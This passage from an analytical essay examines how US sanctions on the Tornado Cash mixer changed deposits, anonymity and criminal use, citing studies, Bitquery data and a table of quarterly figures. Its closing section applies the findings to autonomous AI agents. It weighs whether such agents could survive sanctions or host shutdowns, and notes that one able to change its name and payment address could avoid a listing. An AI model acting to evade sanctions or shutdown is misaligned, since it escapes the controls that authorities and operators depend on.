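Wu and Bear report that criminals first moved to other mixers, which governments then sanctioned or seized. By 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers for services that exchange one cryptocurrency for another or move it between blockchains. This is compatible with the 78 percent figure if many small-scale thieves stayed while a few large-scale ones left.

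Willett cites figures showing that the share of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency that went through mixers rose from 21 percent in 2019 to more than 65 percent in 2021, before the listing. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for the years when the sanctions were in force. The listing may well have slowed the Lazarus Group and cost it money, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### Whether the remaining users were easier to trace

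A thief with a lot of money needs many other deposits to hide among. Suppose he puts 10,000 ether into the pools in one week. In the spring of 2022, when users were depositing about 47,000 ether a week, his deposit would have been about 18 percent of that week's total. In the last three months of 2022, when they were depositing about 4,900 a week, it would have been 67 percent. If 10,000 ether then left the pools soon afterwards, an investigator would have a good idea whose it was.

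The thief could wait, because older deposits also provide cover. The pools' holdings recovered to about 128,000 ether by the end of 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller ether pools held more on average after the listing than before, while the 100-ether pool, which matters most to large thieves, held slightly less. The average before the listing was easy to exceed, however, because it includes the months when the pools were almost empty.

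Wu and Bear think the remaining users appear harder to trace, since so few of them got their money from an exchange. But if the users who were easiest to identify left, those who remain would be harder to trace on average, even though each of them has lost some cover. To settle the question, someone would have to compare how often investigators could match deposits to withdrawals before and after the listing.

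### After the delisting

In April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose by 69 percent and the number of depositing wallets by 134 percent, according to Bitquery.

| Quarter | Ether deposits | Ether deposited | Ether held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
| October to December 2022 | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| January to March 2025 | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
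| April to June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
| April to June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reached a different conclusion, using data on Tornado Cash from Ethereum and two other blockchains until 19 June 2025. Its summary mentions a limited recovery, but its analysis reports that balances kept falling, with no visible rebound. Bitquery's figures are more convincing for Ethereum, because Bitquery publishes the quarterly totals and checked them against a separate record of balances. Wu and Bear also found that more money entered than left in the years after the listing.

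Tornado Cash received 11,419 deposits in July 2026, more than in any other month. Almost two-thirds of them went into the smallest pool, which takes 0.1 ether at a time, but those deposits made up less than 1 percent of the ether deposited. About a third fewer wallets were making deposits than before the sanctions.

The hundred biggest depositors also supply more of the ether now, 42 percent compared with 24 percent before the sanctions. On 5 November 2025, sixteen new wallets deposited a total of 106,940 ether, and the pattern of payments suggests that they were coordinated. On 23 July 2026, someone who had hacked the trading platform Drift deposited $44 million of the day's $57 million, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). Deposits from one person make the pool larger but give other users less anonymity than the same number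 of deposits from different people.

### Other possible causes

All four ether pools were under sanctions, so comparing them can't show what would have happened otherwise. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a similar mixer that the sanctions hadn't affected. Other privacy services are poor substitutes because the sanctions also frightened some of their users, and others had just moved there from Tornado Cash.

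Cryptocurrency prices also fell in 2022, which exaggerates any decline measured in dollars. Between the second and fourth quarters, the dollar value of ether deposits fell by 94 percent, while the amount of ether deposited fell by 90 percent. Brownworth and colleagues allowed for prices in their analysis of the TORN token, but not in their analysis of deposits. Prices are unlikely to explain most of the fall, though, because much of the price crash came between April and June, the mixer's busiest quarter up to then.

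Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the listing, the main websites went offline, and exchanges began to block the mixer's addresses. The website closures and the blocking were largely effects of the listing, but the arrest was a separate event that could have scared users by itself.

Deposits jumped in April 2025, after the delisting, although Storm was still facing trial and ether was cheaper than in the previous quarter. They had not jumped after the appeals court's ruling in November 2024. This suggests that the listing itself had been keeping many people away, although later growth in deposits may have had other causes, including the growth of Ethereum as a whole.

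### Applying the results to AI agents

When some users leave a mixer, it gives the rest less privacy, which encourages more of them to leave. Most AI agents don't have this weakness. A translation agent that loses half its customers can translate just as well for the rest.

Such an agent may still need enough customers to pay its bills. Suppose it earns $100 a day and spends $40. If a listing drives away half its business, it makes a profit of $10 a day. If its business falls by 74 percent, as Tornado Cash's did by the New York Fed's count of deposits, it earns $26 a day and loses $14. With $5,000 in savings, it could continue for almost a year. An agent that made its money by trading might have no customers to lose.

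An agent on a rented server can be stopped by the company that hosts it. Blender could also be stopped, unlike the pools, so the Tornado Cash figures may understate what sanctions could do to such an agent. They may overstate the effect on an agent that can change its name and payment address, because customers can avoid a listed agent only if they recognise it. The pools' addresses could not change, so anyone with OFAC's list knew which ones to avoid.
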